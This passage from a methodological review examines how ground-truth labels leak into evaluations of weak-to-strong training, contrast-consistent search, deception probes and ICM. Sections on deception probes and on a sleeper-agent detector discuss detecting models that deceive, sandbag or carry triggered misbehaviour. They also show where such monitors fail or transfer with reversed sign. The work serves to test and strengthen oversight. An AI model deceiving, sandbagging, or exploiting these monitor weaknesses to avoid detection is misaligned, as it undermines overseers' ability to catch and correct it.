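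A student trained with the confidence loss copies fewer of the teacher's errors, so it gains less from a well-chosen stopping point. If Burns and colleagues had used ground-truth labels to choose when to stop every run, ordinary training would have gained about 15 points and the confidence loss about 5, reducing the measured advantage of the confidence loss by about 10 points. The leak would have favoured the baseline, whereas the shared leak in the civil war audit favoured the more complex models.

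### Choices beyond the checkpoint

Burns and colleagues avoided this leak in their main experiments. On language tasks, they used agreement with the weak labels to decide when to stop training. They trained for a fixed five epochs on chess puzzles and a fixed single epoch on reward modelling. The correct labels still influenced the rest of the project through the repeated scoring described earlier.

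The appendix gives more detail on the safeguard of holding out GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks. The team tuned its settings only on smaller models and on eight of the 22 language datasets, so results on the other datasets show how well the settings work on tasks that did not influence them. A developer could do the same in practice by tuning on tasks that people can label and applying the settings to a task that they cannot. This protects well against settings that suit only the tuning tasks, but it supports a claim about methods tuned with labels from other tasks, not about methods developed without labels.

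A user with a new, unlabelled task also would not know which method to choose. Burns and colleagues got their best results with the confidence loss on language tasks, with a chain of intermediate-sized models on chess, and with the extra training on conversation text in reward modelling. The chain of models helped only slightly on language tasks and not at all in reward modelling. The team learned this by scoring each method against the correct answers, which the user would not have. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that none of their methods works consistently in all settings.

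The confidence loss also assumes balanced classes, since it sets the threshold for rounding so that exactly half of the examples in each batch count as positive. This suits the datasets that Burns and colleagues used, because they had balanced them using the correct labels. The threshold made little difference in most cases but improved the results significantly in a few. For unbalanced data, they suggest estimating the share of positive examples from the weak model's predictions, which would need no correct labels.

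### A replication that stopped on weak labels

The open-source research group EleutherAI repeated the experiment with public models, using Qwen1.5 with 0.5 billion parameters as the teacher and Llama 3 with 8 billion as the student. It split each dataset into four parts. The teacher learned from correct labels on one part and labelled two others, one for training the student and one for deciding when to stop training. EleutherAI used correct labels on the fourth part to compute the final scores. It calculated PGR from AUROC instead of accuracy.

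PGR was positive on all 21 datasets where the models left room for improvement. On four others, the teacher, the student and the ceiling were all nearly perfect. The basic effect therefore does not depend on using correct labels to choose the checkpoint, although pretraining on similar tasks may have helped the students in both studies.

The proposed improvements did less well. EleutherAI tried other loss functions, retraining on the student's own labels, and several ways of using probes to filter or replace weak labels, but none was consistently better than ordinary training. The confidence loss beat plain cross-entropy on 16 of the 21 datasets, but a test of the average difference gave only weak evidence of an improvement (*p* = 0.135). This is consistent with Burns and colleagues, who found large gains from the confidence loss only when the student was far larger than the teacher.

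### Two earlier warnings from language processing

Researchers in language processing had already found that methods designed for settings with few labels often used many labels to select models. In weakly supervised learning, for example, a model learns from cheap, error-prone labels, often produced by simple rules such as keyword matches. Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Weaker Than You Think*, noticed that these methods appeared to train only on weak labels but also used correctly labelled validation examples, sometimes thousands, to decide when to stop training and for other purposes.

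They tested five methods on eight English datasets under three conditions. In the first, they selected the settings and stopping point with correct validation labels. In the second, they used validation labels from the same error-prone rules. In the third, they picked settings at random, which was possible only for the methods that can run without validation data. To see whether training was worthwhile at all, they computed each method's relative gain over the weak labels themselves:

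*G* = (*P*_method − *P*_weak) / *P*_weak

Here *P* is accuracy or a similar score. Every method beat the weak labels when validation used correct labels, but barely did so when validation used weak labels. In the latter case, the selected models were no better than those with random settings.

By contrast, EleutherAI's students did improve on their teacher when the stopping point was chosen using weak labels. Pretraining may be one reason. Zhu and colleagues compared versions of the language model RoBERTa pretrained on different amounts of text. Early in training on weak labels, the version with the most pretraining predicted the correct labels better than the weak ones. A version with far less pretraining quickly fitted the weak labels and struggled to beat them at any point. Llama 3 was pretrained on much more text than any of these versions, so it may depend less on careful selection.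 The errors in the weak labels also differ, since a keyword rule and a small language model make different mistakes.

The second warning concerns few-shot learning, in which a language model learns a task from a handful of examples. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) argued that earlier work had used many more labelled examples to choose the prompt and other settings. They tested how well models perform when researchers make those choices with only those few examples.

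In their main experiment, Perez and colleagues had nine language models complete facts such as a person's place of birth, with five examples per type of fact and about 12 candidate prompts. They chose among the prompts by cross-validation, which holds out one of the five examples at a time and checks how well the model predicts it from the others. They also tried a related criterion based on how well the model predicts each example from the ones before it. The chosen prompts were on average 5 to 7 percentage points less accurate than the best prompt, and achieved only 20 to 40% of the possible improvement over an average prompt. The best prompt probably owes some of its lead to luck, since the researchers identified it by its accuracy on test examples.

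The selection was also unreliable. For most model sizes, prompts chosen by cross-validation beat the average prompt only about 56% of the time, and in about 27% of cases they lowered accuracy by around 13%. Using up to 40 labelled examples did not clearly help.

Perez and colleagues also tested checkpoint selection with ADAPET, then the leading few-shot method on a collection of eight language tasks. ADAPET had used validation labels to choose one of four checkpoints and one of four values for another setting. They reran it with 32 labelled examples in total. The best of the 16 combinations averaged 77.2, and a random combination averaged 73.9. Combinations chosen by cross-validation averaged 73.0 and those chosen by the other criterion 73.4, both slightly worse than choosing at random. Both scores were also below the 74.1 and 76.8 reported for two earlier methods, so ADAPET's apparent progress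 over those methods had depended on the validation labels.

Even methods described as needing no examples can use labels to choose settings. CLIP is a model that matches images with text. Perez and colleagues found from its published code that its developers had tuned the prompts for its "zero-shot" image classification on a training set of 1.28 million labelled images. The developers had reported that better prompts alone raised accuracy by 5%.

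### Which labels select the model in later work

Recent weak-to-strong papers vary in how they choose their settings. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had a weak model answer each mathematics question ten times and kept only the questions on which agreement among the answers reached a threshold. They trained a strong model on these, had it answer the discarded questions, and added its most consistent answers to the training data. They compared several thresholds by accuracy on the evaluation questions and reported the peak result, a PGR of 120.5% for Llama 3 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

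Their other figures allow an estimate of how much the choice of threshold matters. After the first stage of training, four thresholds gave accuracies from 78.99 to 80.28%. The reported scores imply a teacher accuracy of about 74.8% and a ceiling of about 80.4%, so the PGRs ranged from 75 to 99%. Ordinary weak-to-strong training reached a PGR of 7%. The main finding therefore holds at all four thresholds, but a user who could not compare them might get a PGR 24 points below the reported first-stage result.

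Some of these differences are also too small to distinguish from chance. On a harder set of 500 problems, the second stage of training raised Llama 3's accuracy from 34.4% to 35.2%, or four more correct answers, which raised PGR by 8.5 points. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the best thresholds vary considerably between tasks and leave automatic selection to future work.

Lang and colleagues avoided tuning for each task. They used the default settings of the code that OpenAI published with the original weak-to-strong study, trained for two epochs, and kept their method's four additional settings the same in all experiments. This is better protection, though default settings can also carry information from labels. Perez and colleagues advise against reusing settings that earlier work tuned on the same benchmark. All three datasets that Lang and colleagues used were in the original study,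 but it reports its results under numbers instead of dataset names, so readers cannot tell from those results whether the three were among the eight used for tuning.

Their method also includes a classifier that predicts whether the strong model knows the answer to a question. The classifier learns from correct labels on a different dataset, and the choice of that dataset affects the result. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the method scored 83.39% with the dataset used for the main results, against 83.33% for the best competing method. With two other datasets it scored 83.20% and 82.99%, both below the competing method.

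Uzunoğlu and colleagues also train a filter on correct labels, to predict which of the teacher's answers are right, and they state that the method assumes access to such labels. For general knowledge, they trained the filter on one labelled benchmark, then used it to select training examples from five others without using their labels. In five of eight comparisons, the resulting students were statistically indistinguishable from students trained on the same number of correct labels, and in one they were better. The filter worked less well when the task format changed, for instance from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles. The claim is therefore limited to tasks for which labels are available on a related task in the same format.

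Researchers may also use labels when they try to predict how well weak-to-strong training will work. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proposes a quantity, computed from the models' internal representations, that should correlate with the student's performance. Two of its experiments used fixed settings. In the third, the researchers tuned the settings for each dataset over a grid of 98 combinations and reported the best result. In another experiment, they found a positive correlation under most settings they tried, so the relationship is probably real. But the correlation reported in the third experiment is a best case, because someone without labels could not compute it and so would not know which combination to use.

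### The defence that a few labels are usually available

A complete absence of labels is arguably unrealistic. A developer with thousands of unlabelled examples can often pay an expert to label a few dozen, and it would be wasteful not to use them to choose a checkpoint. Zhu and colleagues found that, in most cases, a handful of correct validation labels was enough for the methods to outperform the weak labels, and that the benefit of adding more usually levelled off at around 30 per class.

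If a method uses such labels, though, researchers should count them and compare the method with training directly on them. In the earlier example, a team might use 200 labelled statements to choose the checkpoint of its "unsupervised" classifier, which then scores 85%. If an ordinary classifier trained on those 200 statements scores 86%, the new method has saved no labelling. Perez and colleagues give the general rule that a method tuned on validation data should be compared with supervised learning that trains on the training and validation data together. They count every example used to decide any aspect of the method, including the prompt and the training objective.

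Zhu and colleagues ran this comparison by training models directly on the correct labels that other methods had used for validation. They used fixed settings and no early stopping, so the baseline needed no validation labels. With fewer than five examples per class, COSINE, one of the best weakly supervised methods, was ahead. On most of the text classification tasks, direct training overtook it with 10 to 20 examples per class. For finding names in text, direct training needed 50 labelled sentences to overtake COSINE on one dataset and 400 on another. Zhu and colleagues also point to an earlier few-shot method that reached 85.9% on a news classification task with four labelled examples in total, while COSINE needed 20 for validation to reach 84.2%.

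Weak labels can also be combined with correct ones. Zhu and colleagues trained a model first on the weak labels and then on the few correct ones, which matched or beat more sophisticated methods, even when those also received extra training on the correct labels. With 50 correct labels per class, however, adding the weak labels improved the result by less than 1% on six of the eight datasets. These experiments used rule-based weak labels and a fairly small model, so the break-even points for weak-to-strong training may be quite different.

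The defence fails for tasks on which no expert can supply even a few reliable labels, which are the tasks weak-to-strong research is ultimately about. EleutherAI notes that results vary so much between tasks that researchers would need a validation set for these tasks too, with labels more reliable than ordinary human judgement.

*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) proves that more unlabelled data cannot always replace ground-truth labels. Its example has students that learn linearly from several weak teachers, and two possible sets of true answers. The unlabelled data, the teachers' answers and the trained students are identical in both cases. One student does worse than its teacher if the first set is true (a mean squared error of 4.25 against 3.25) but better if the second is true (8.25 against 11.25). Without correct labels, any rule for deciding whether the student improved on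 its teacher will therefore be wrong at least half the time in one of the two cases.

The same analysis gives some support to using a few labels. Li and Cai prove that the number of labels needed to choose among *m* teachers depends on how many differences between the resulting students the unlabelled data leave unresolved (at most *m* − 1), not on the size of the student's representation. They also show that combining weak teachers with correct labels beats every method that uses those labels alone when the labels are few compared with the complexity of the task and the best mixture of teachers already captures most of the answer.

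## Fixing the sign, layer or threshold of a probe with test labels

A probe turns a model's internal activations into a score. To get an answer from that score, researchers have to decide which of the model's layers to read, which end of the scale means "true", and where to set the cutoff. They often choose the options that do best on the test set. These choices can matter as much as training, since reversing the scale turns a probe that is wrong 75% of the time into one that is right 75% of the time.

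### Contrast-consistent search

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS). The method is meant to answer yes-or-no questions from a language model's activations, without using labels or the model's output, which may repeat human errors. CCS relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

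CCS first turns each question into a contrast pair. "Are cats mammals?" becomes "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", written *x*⁺ and *x*⁻. One of the two is true, but the method has no information about which. The researchers run both texts through the model and record its activations, φ(*x*⁺) and φ(*x*⁻), at the last token (a word or part of a word).

The most obvious difference between the two groups of activations is that one comes from texts ending in "Yes" and the other from texts ending in "No". To remove this difference, CCS subtracts each group's average:

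φ̃(*x*⁺) = φ(*x*⁺) − μ⁺ and φ̃(*x*⁻) = φ(*x*⁻) − μ⁻

The hope is that the main difference left within a pair is which statement is true. A linear probe then maps each normalised activation to a probability *p*(*x*) that the statement is true. Training minimises the sum of two losses, averaged over all questions:

*L*_consistency = [*p*(*x*⁺) − (1 − *p*(*x*⁻))]²

*L*_confidence = min{*p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻)}²

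The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve this by answering 0.5 every time, so the confidence loss pushes the smaller probability towards zero. To answer a question, CCS averages its two estimates of "Yes", ½[*p*(*x*⁺) + 1 − *p*(*x*⁻)], and checks whether the result is above 0.5.

Burns, Ye and colleagues made several other choices without labels. For example, they trained each probe ten times from random starting points and kept the one with the lowest loss. CCS was 71.2% accurate on average across five models and ten datasets. Asking the models directly, with a correction for any bias towards one answer, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on correct labels gave 83.7%.

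### The missing bit

Suppose a probe assigns a probability of 0.9 to "Are cats mammals? Yes" and 0.1 to "Are cats mammals? No". Its consistency loss is 0 and its confidence loss is 0.01. A probe that assigns 0.1 to the first and 0.9 to the second has the same losses. Whenever the two probabilities add up to 1, replacing *p* with 1 − *p* leaves the loss unchanged, so a probe that gets every question right can have the same loss as one that gets every question wrong. Training can find the line that separates true from false, but the one bit of information that specifies which side is true has to come from elsewhere.

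Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved a more general result. Let *h*(*q*) be any property of a question that is either 0 or 1, such as whether the question mentions an animal. A probe with *p*(*x*⁺) = *h*(*q*) and *p*(*x*⁻) = 1 − *h*(*q*) has a loss of zero. The theorem shows that such probes exist, but a linear probe may be unable to express them, and training may not find them, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran an experiment. They added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film-review prompts. The unsupervised methods then did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones, while many CCS runs identified the added word with 100% accuracy. The missing bit only settles the choice between a property and its opposite, so it can't make a probe track truth if the probe has found a different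 property.

Burns, Ye and colleagues used the test labels to choose the bit. They computed the accuracy of both possible assignments on each test set and reported the higher one, which they describe as a simplification. This fails the label-changing condition because reversing all the test labels would also reverse the classifier's answers, so its score would stay the same.

### Why 50% was the wrong baseline

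If a probe's accuracy with a fixed sign is *a*, choosing the better sign gives

max(*a*, 1 − *a*) = ½ + |*a* − ½|,

which is never below 50%. Suppose random directions in a model's activations are 75% accurate half the time and 25% accurate otherwise. Their average accuracy is 50%, as one would expect of something random. If a researcher picks the better sign each time, every one of them scores 75%.

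Luck on a small test set would explain only a little of this. If a probe guessed at random on each question, picking the better sign on 400 balanced questions, the usual size of the CCS test sets, would give an accuracy of about 52% on average. A random direction can do much better if the model's activations for true and false statements are far apart, because many directions will then separate them to some extent, about half of them with the sign reversed.

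Fabien Roger tested this in a 2023 replication of CCS by scoring untrained probes with random weights. With the better sign, they averaged about 75% accuracy on some of the easier datasets. CCS still did better, but by less than a comparison with 50% suggested. Roger also trained CCS repeatedly, requiring each new probe to be at right angles to all the earlier ones. Accuracy fell only slightly over 20 rounds, so CCS had found one of many directions that separate true from false.

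Burns agreed that a random baseline was a good idea but replied that CCS still beat it by a wide margin, since going from 75% to 95% accuracy cuts the error rate from 25% to 5%. Burns also doubted that random directions would do so well on most models and datasets. Both points are reasonable, since Roger used only two models, and only datasets on which a supervised probe reached at least 90% accuracy. But the original paper's average result of 71.2% includes harder datasets and weaker models. The accuracy of random probes matters a great deal for interpreting that average, and the paper did not measure it.

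Later studies adopted the baseline. Farquhar and colleagues used a random probe as the floor for their comparisons. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, scored ten million random probes to compare a result with the whole distribution as well as its average. The spread matters whenever researchers try many directions. In a 2024 study of "sleeper agents" (models deliberately trained to misbehave when a trigger appears), Anthropic found that random directions generally made poor detectors, but the best of 1,000 reached an AUROC of 0.953.

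### Training on the test questions

Roger also pointed out that the paper's illustration of CCS's confidence and consistency used questions from the training data. Burns replied that the split between training and test data is not very important for an unsupervised method, because CCS needs no labels and someone who wants answers to very hard questions can always include those questions in the training data.

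In their tests of whether a CCS probe works on another dataset, Burns, Ye and colleagues normalised each dataset separately, so a user would need a collection of unlabelled questions of the new kind before the probe could answer one. Separate normalisation is right if the method is meant to answer a whole batch of questions, but not if it must classify each new statement alone, as a monitor must.

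Whether training on test inputs inflates the score is a separate question. Dubey (2024), in *Evaluating the fairness of task-adaptive pretraining on unlabeled test data*, tested this for a different unsupervised step, extra pretraining. For each of 25 text classification tasks, Dubey further pretrained one copy of a language model on the unlabelled test texts and another copy on the same number of separate texts. Dubey then trained both copies on the same 50 or 100 labelled examples and compared their scores on the same test. If pretraining on the test texts inflates the score, the first copy should score higher.

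Extra pretraining on separate texts raised average accuracy by 2.2 to 6.3 percentage points across models and sample sizes. Replacing those texts with the test texts made little difference, changing average accuracy by between −0.39 and +0.48 points. Averaged over the settings, 12 tasks showed a small gain and 13 a small loss, all under one point. The result held when Dubey deliberately overtrained one of the models, and when a larger model, Mistral 7B, answered without any labelled examples.

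Dubey repeated each comparison 20 to 100 times with different samples. With one sample per task, as is common in benchmarks, the analysis would have shown an apparently significant bias in either direction about 47% of the time.

These experiments give some support to Burns's reply, but they don't test CCS. Dubey's models learned to predict the test texts, whereas CCS looks for a direction that splits the test questions into two groups, so it can fit the peculiarities of those questions more directly. Dubey cites earlier work on tabular data in which unsupervised preprocessing biased scores upwards or downwards, depending on the problem.

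Roger's replication shows that whether the split matters also depends on what is being measured. On new questions, CCS probes stayed accurate, but their loss was sometimes higher than the 0.2 a probe would get by answering 0.4 every time. The probes often rated both "Yes" and "No" as true, or both as false. The split may matter little for claims about accuracy, as Burns argued, but it matters a lot for the claim that CCS finds a direction that behaves consistently, as truth should. Burns's argument also covers only the use of the questions, whereas the probe's sign was set using their labels, which a user would not have.

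### Fixing the sign without test labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues describe how to find the sign using logic alone. Suppose CCS puts two statements in different groups, so that one should be true and the other false. Joining them with "and" produces a false statement, and whichever group the probe puts it in is the "false" group. This works only if the model can evaluate combined statements and the probe classifies them correctly. The researchers present the method as possible in principle and did not use it for their reported scores.

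Another way is to take the sign from related data that people can label. Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" was in the prompt and to make systematic errors when the name was "Bob". In their main test, they trained probes on Alice's easy questions, used the labels for those questions to fix the sign, and applied the probes to Bob's hard questions. CCS recovered 54% of the gap in AUROC between a probe for Bob's answers and one for the truth, compared with 75% for the best supervised method. Because the sign stayed fixed, these probes could have had an AUROC below 0.5 on Bob's questions.

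A few labels from the task itself would also be enough to choose the sign. For a probe that is 71% accurate, checking 25 labelled questions would reveal the right sign about 99% of the time. Picking whichever sign scores better on the test set is therefore nearly harmless for a probe that works well on one dataset, but it also raises the scores of probes that don't work. If a researcher chooses the sign again for every dataset, as in the original CCS evaluations, the results will not reveal when a direction that means "true" on one dataset means "false" on the next.

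In its sleeper agent study, Anthropic chose the probe's sign from the meaning of the training examples. It computed the difference between a model's activations after "Are you doing something dangerous? yes" and after the same question with "no", and treated the "yes" direction as dangerous. A similar pair, asking whether the model was a helpful AI, gave an AUROC of 0.993. As a control, the researchers tried questions whose answers had no clear connection with danger. Some of the resulting detectors would have done better with the sign reversed, but the researchers didn't reverse them because "that's not information we would have access to" in a realistic setting.

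### Choosing the layer

A language model processes text through a series of layers, often several dozen, and a probe can read any of them. Burns, Ye and colleagues mostly used the last layer for simplicity. This fixed rule leaks no information from the test labels, but a middle layer worked better for some of their models.

Mallen and colleagues propose a rule that needs labels only from the data on which the probe learns. Let AUROC(*l*) be the score of a probe at layer *l* on held-out examples of that data, and AUROC_max the best score at any layer. They take the earliest layer for which

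AUROC(*l*) − 0.5 ≥ 0.95 · (AUROC_max − 0.5).

If the best layer scores 0.90, the rule picks the first that reaches 0.88. Applying the rule doesn't require the test labels, but they may have influenced its design, because Mallen and colleagues proposed it after seeing, in their own experiments and earlier work, that middle layers tend to generalize better than later ones. An independent dataset would be a better test of the rule.

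*Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, by Yen (2026), shows how much a probe's score can depend on the layer. Yen gave a language model biographies in which one year was wrong and prompted it to split them into separate claims, correcting any errors. The model restored the true year in 108 claims and copied the wrong one in 62. Yen then tested whether a probe could tell these two groups apart. The probe had been trained on another dataset, in which a text contradicts a model's memory. The table gives its AUROC for different ways of choosing the layer and sign. The first two rows are averages of the values Yen reports for 21 layers.

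| Choice of layer and sign | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Average layer, sign fixed by training | 0.62 |
| Average layer, better sign chosen with test labels | 0.68 |
| Layer 20, chosen by accuracy on the training dataset | 0.63 |
| Layer 28, chosen with test labels | 0.98 |

Random directions can also score well, so the almost perfect result in the last row is misleading on its own. At layer 28, 95% of random directions scored between 0.09 and 0.91, so about one in 20 would exceed 0.91 if given whichever sign scored higher. After a correction for testing 21 layers, only layer 28 beat random directions, and only under two of three ways of generating them. Yen concludes that none of the selection rules was reliable and recommends reporting the scores of all layers.

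The original method of choosing layer 20 was also flawed. The training dataset contains pairs of nearly identical examples with opposite labels, and a random split often put one in the training data and the other in the held-out data. At layer 8, this lowered held-out accuracy to 24%. Keeping each pair on the same side of the split raised it to 56%.

### When a leak makes a negative result stronger

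Canavan and colleagues, including Roger, continue this practice. They choose the sign of their unsupervised probes by AUROC, and they use the layer where CCS performs best on GSM8K, a school mathematics dataset, before they add any misleading features. Their main conclusion, however, is that no method they tried works reliably on their harder datasets. Using labels this way usually raises scores, so methods that fail with this help would probably do no better without it.

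The chosen layer may have been a better choice for CCS and the original mathematics problems than for the other methods and datasets. Choosing it could also exaggerate the fall in accuracy when misleading features are added, because the layer may have done well on the original problems partly by luck. Any change to the problems should remove that luck, but when Canavan and colleagues changed only the grammatical tense of a solution, most methods stayed within two percentage points of their original accuracy. The selection effect is therefore probably too small to explain the falls of more than ten points when a character endorsed one of the solutions.

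The positive findings are less secure. Canavan and colleagues were surprised that CCS did as well or better when its training set contained only incorrect solutions. Such a training set might reverse the probe's direction. If it did, choosing the sign by AUROC would hide the reversal, and a user without labels would get the answers backwards. The sign also affects comparisons between methods, because a probe trained on labelled easy questions has a fixed sign and can score below 0.5, while an unsupervised probe whose sign is chosen afterwards cannot.

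### Setting the threshold of a deception probe

Deception probes are meant to flag responses in which a model is being deceptive. Researchers usually train them on labelled examples, which fixes their sign. But the examples show simple or artificial deception, and researchers hope the probes will also detect other kinds, for which labels may not exist.

A monitor also needs a threshold above which it raises an alarm. Choosing that threshold with test labels inflates accuracy, but not AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold. For a useless probe tested on 100 honest and 100 deceptive responses, the best threshold would give an accuracy of about 54% on average, or about 56% if the researcher could also choose the sign.

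Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, avoided this in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. They trained their main probe on simple facts that a model stated under instructions to be honest or dishonest. The probe had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 on their test datasets, which included concealed insider trading and deliberate underperformance on capability tests (sandbagging). They set its threshold to flag 1% of responses in ordinary chats unrelated to deception, and at that threshold it caught 95 to 99% of the deceptive responses.

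A developer could set a threshold this way without any examples of deception, but the 1% false alarm rate applies only to chats like the ones used to set it. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* that a probe of this kind often flagged harmless fiction. The probe's other settings may also have been chosen using the deception datasets. For example, the probe used layer 22 of the model's 80, and a threshold set on chats cannot correct for any advantage gained by choosing that layer.

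### Probes that point the wrong way

A 2026 transfer test ran the responses that Apollo Research had released through five smaller open models, with 1 to 9 billion parameters. For each model, one probe was trained on each of three datasets (roleplaying, insider trading and sandbagging) and scored on the other two. The layer was fixed in advance at the same relative depth as layer 22 of 80. The probes had average AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.91 on held-out examples from their own dataset, but averaged 0.468 on the other datasets, slightly worse than chance.

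Probes trained on roleplaying did especially badly on sandbagging, with AUROCs between 0.157 and 0.273, because they usually ranked deceptive responses below honest ones. Reversing their scores would raise the AUROCs to about 0.73 to 0.84, but finding out that the scores need reversing requires labelled examples of sandbagging. Applying the rule used to evaluate CCS would have produced the higher figures, making the worst failures in the test look like fairly good results. The probes may also have learned something about style instead of deception, since the roleplaying dataset consists of free dialogue and the sandbagging dataset consists of multiple-choice answers.

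*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) tests the same transfer, from roleplaying to sandbagging, and reports an AUROC of 0.606 for Llama 3.1 8B, against 0.157 in the transfer test. Its probe uses layer 15, while the transfer test used a layer just over a quarter of the way through the model. Other details may differ too, so the layer may not explain the whole gap. Yoo and Skapars took layer 15 from earlier work, where it had the highest AUROC across different kinds of data, so its selection depended on labels from several domains. If those domains included any of Yoo and Skapars's test datasets, test labels influenced the choice of layer, even though Yoo and Skapars didn't use them to choose it themselves.

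They are explicit about their use of labels in the rest of the method. They looked for a small set of directions in the activations that would let a probe trained on roleplaying transfer to other datasets. In one version, they chose the directions using labels from part of the target dataset and scored the probe on the rest. This raised the AUROC on sandbagging to 0.832, which they call an upper bound on transfer performance. In another version, a language model chose the directions from descriptions of what each seemed to represent, without target data, and the AUROC was 0.662. On reports about insider trading, the two versions scored 0.929 and 0.881, compared with 0.706 for an ordinary probe. Reporting both versions lets readers see how much of the improvement depends on target labels.

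### Picking the best prompt for each dataset

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes with different combinations of instructions, training facts, layers and ways of averaging over a response. The instructions that told the model to be honest or dishonest accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the layer for only 2.7%, though they compared just three layers. They scored the combinations and chose the probe that was best on average using 50 labelled responses from each of three evaluation datasets, which they left out of the final evaluation.

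Natarajan and colleagues chose the probes behind their headline result differently. They wrote instructions for 16 types of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and white lies, and trained a probe for each. They then scored all the probes on each of ten evaluation datasets and reported the best one for each dataset. The average AUROC rose from 0.689 with the standard instructions to 0.797. They used the same labels to select each probe and to score it, so 0.797 is the performance of a user who already knows which probe will work best on each dataset. They state this procedure openly.

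They also stress that every dataset had at least one specialised probe that beat the standard one. This is weaker evidence than it sounds. The scores of the 16 probes fall into four groups, and within most groups they are strongly correlated. If the 16 probes amounted to four independent attempts, each with an even chance of beating the standard probe, at least one would succeed on a given dataset about 94% of the time. All ten datasets would have at least one success about half the time.

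Chance is unlikely to explain the largest gain, from 0.374 to 0.697 on a dataset in which models lie about facts they know. But the standard probe had the wrong sign there, and reversing it would have given 0.626. The best instructions for this dataset described lying under pressure, which fits its scenarios, and those for sandbagging described concealment. These matches support the recommendation to build probes for particular kinds of deception. To measure the benefit without leakage, researchers could choose the instructions based on a description of each dataset before scoring any probe on it, or using labelled examples that they then leave out of the test.

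## Labels recoverable from how the dataset was built

Label information can enter an evaluation while researchers assemble the dataset, as well as later, when they choose a checkpoint or the sign of a probe. They may use the correct answers to decide which examples to keep, which ones belong together and how many of each kind to include. Traces of these decisions remain in the data even after researchers delete the label column.

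A file of 200 unlabeled statements has 2^200 possible true/false labelings. Knowing how the researchers built the file can rule out most of these labelings.

| What the method can use | Possible labellings left |
|---|---|
| The statements alone | 2^200 |
| Exactly half of the statements are true | about 2^196 |
| The statements form 100 pairs, each with one true and one false | 2^100 |
| The statements are ten answers to each of 20 questions, and the file shows which answers share a label | 2^20 |

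A balance of true and false statements reveals little about any single statement, but it helps a method set its threshold and reject a labelling in which everything is true. Pairing each true statement with a false one halves the number of decisions. If a question has its statements grouped by label, the method only has to decide which group is true.

Filtering instead removes hard cases. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, by Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, describes ETHICS, a benchmark of moral scenarios whose creators discarded ambiguous items, for instance by requiring four of five raters to agree. Someone with only unrated scenarios could not filter them this way.

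A method can legitimately use a dataset's structure if a user could produce that structure without labels. For example, anyone can pair "reply A is better than reply B" with "reply B is better than reply A" and know that both can't be true, without knowing which reply is better. But pairing a blog post by a man with one by a woman requires knowing each writer's gender.

### How Internal Coherence Maximization labels a dataset

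Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), Wen and colleagues' search for labels that a pretrained model can predict from one another, depends on this kind of structure. Wen, Ankner and colleagues, in *Unsupervised Elicitation*, their own summary of the work, define the mutual predictability of a labelled dataset *D* as

*P*(*D*) = Σ log *P*_θ(*y*_i | *x*_i, *D* without example *i*).

Here *x*_i is an example, *y*_i is its proposed label, and *P*_θ is the probability that the model gives to this label after reading all the other examples with their labels. The full score also penalises contradictions:

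*U*(*D*) = α · *P*(*D*) − *I*(*D*),

where *I*(*D*) counts the pairs of labels that contradict each other and α sets the weight of predictability.

The penalty matters because giving every example the same label makes the labels very predictable but useless. When Wen and colleagues removed the consistency rules, the search almost always did this on Alpaca, a set of paired chatbot replies that people had ranked for helpfulness and harmlessness. It rarely did so on TruthfulQA, a set of answers to questions about common misconceptions.

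The search starts with eight randomly labelled examples. It then repeatedly picks an example, proposes a label and repairs any contradictions with the existing labels. It keeps the change if the score rises, and keeps it with probability e^(−Δ/*T*) if the score falls by Δ. The "temperature" *T* drops from 10 to 0.01 during the search, so the search becomes steadily less likely to keep changes that lower the score.

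Wen and colleagues then had Llama 3.1 models learn from the ICM labels, from the datasets' correct labels, or from labels that GPT-4o had produced. A revised version of their paper gives these test accuracies, in per cent:

| Dataset | Correct labels | ICM labels | GPT-4o labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (solutions to school mathematics problems) | 78.1 | 77.0 | 75.1 |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0 | 90.9 | 81.9 |
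| Alpaca | 65.5 | 68.0 | 65.2 |
| Gender (which of two blog posts a man wrote) | 80.5 | 79.7 | 77.0 |

On this evidence, ICM roughly matches the correct labels on all four datasets.

### Answers grouped by their correct labels

*Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, January 2026) reported a leak in ICM's TruthfulQA result. Each TruthfulQA question comes with several answers, and ICM has to label each answer true or false. According to the paper, ICM's consistency rule for this dataset came from the ground-truth labels. The rule required two answers to the same question to receive the same label if their correct labels matched, and opposite labels if they didn't.

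A model that can judge one easy answer can therefore label all the others. Shrivastava and colleagues give the example "What is the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host the national government?" The dataset's answers include London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg, all labelled false. A model that is unsure about Saint Petersburg but sure that London hosts the British government can label both correctly, because the rule links their labels.

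The leak helps even if no answer is easy. Suppose a model judges each of five answers correctly 70% of the time, independently of the others, and the method has the information that all five share a label. It can then take a majority vote, which is right if at least three of the five judgements are right:

10 · 0.7³ · 0.3² + 5 · 0.7⁴ · 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84.

All five labels are now correct 84% of the time, although the model has learned nothing new about the question. If the question has four more answers with the opposite label, all nine judgements inform the same decision and the accuracy rises to 90%. ICM adds up log-probabilities instead of counting votes, which has a similar effect but gives confident judgements more weight.

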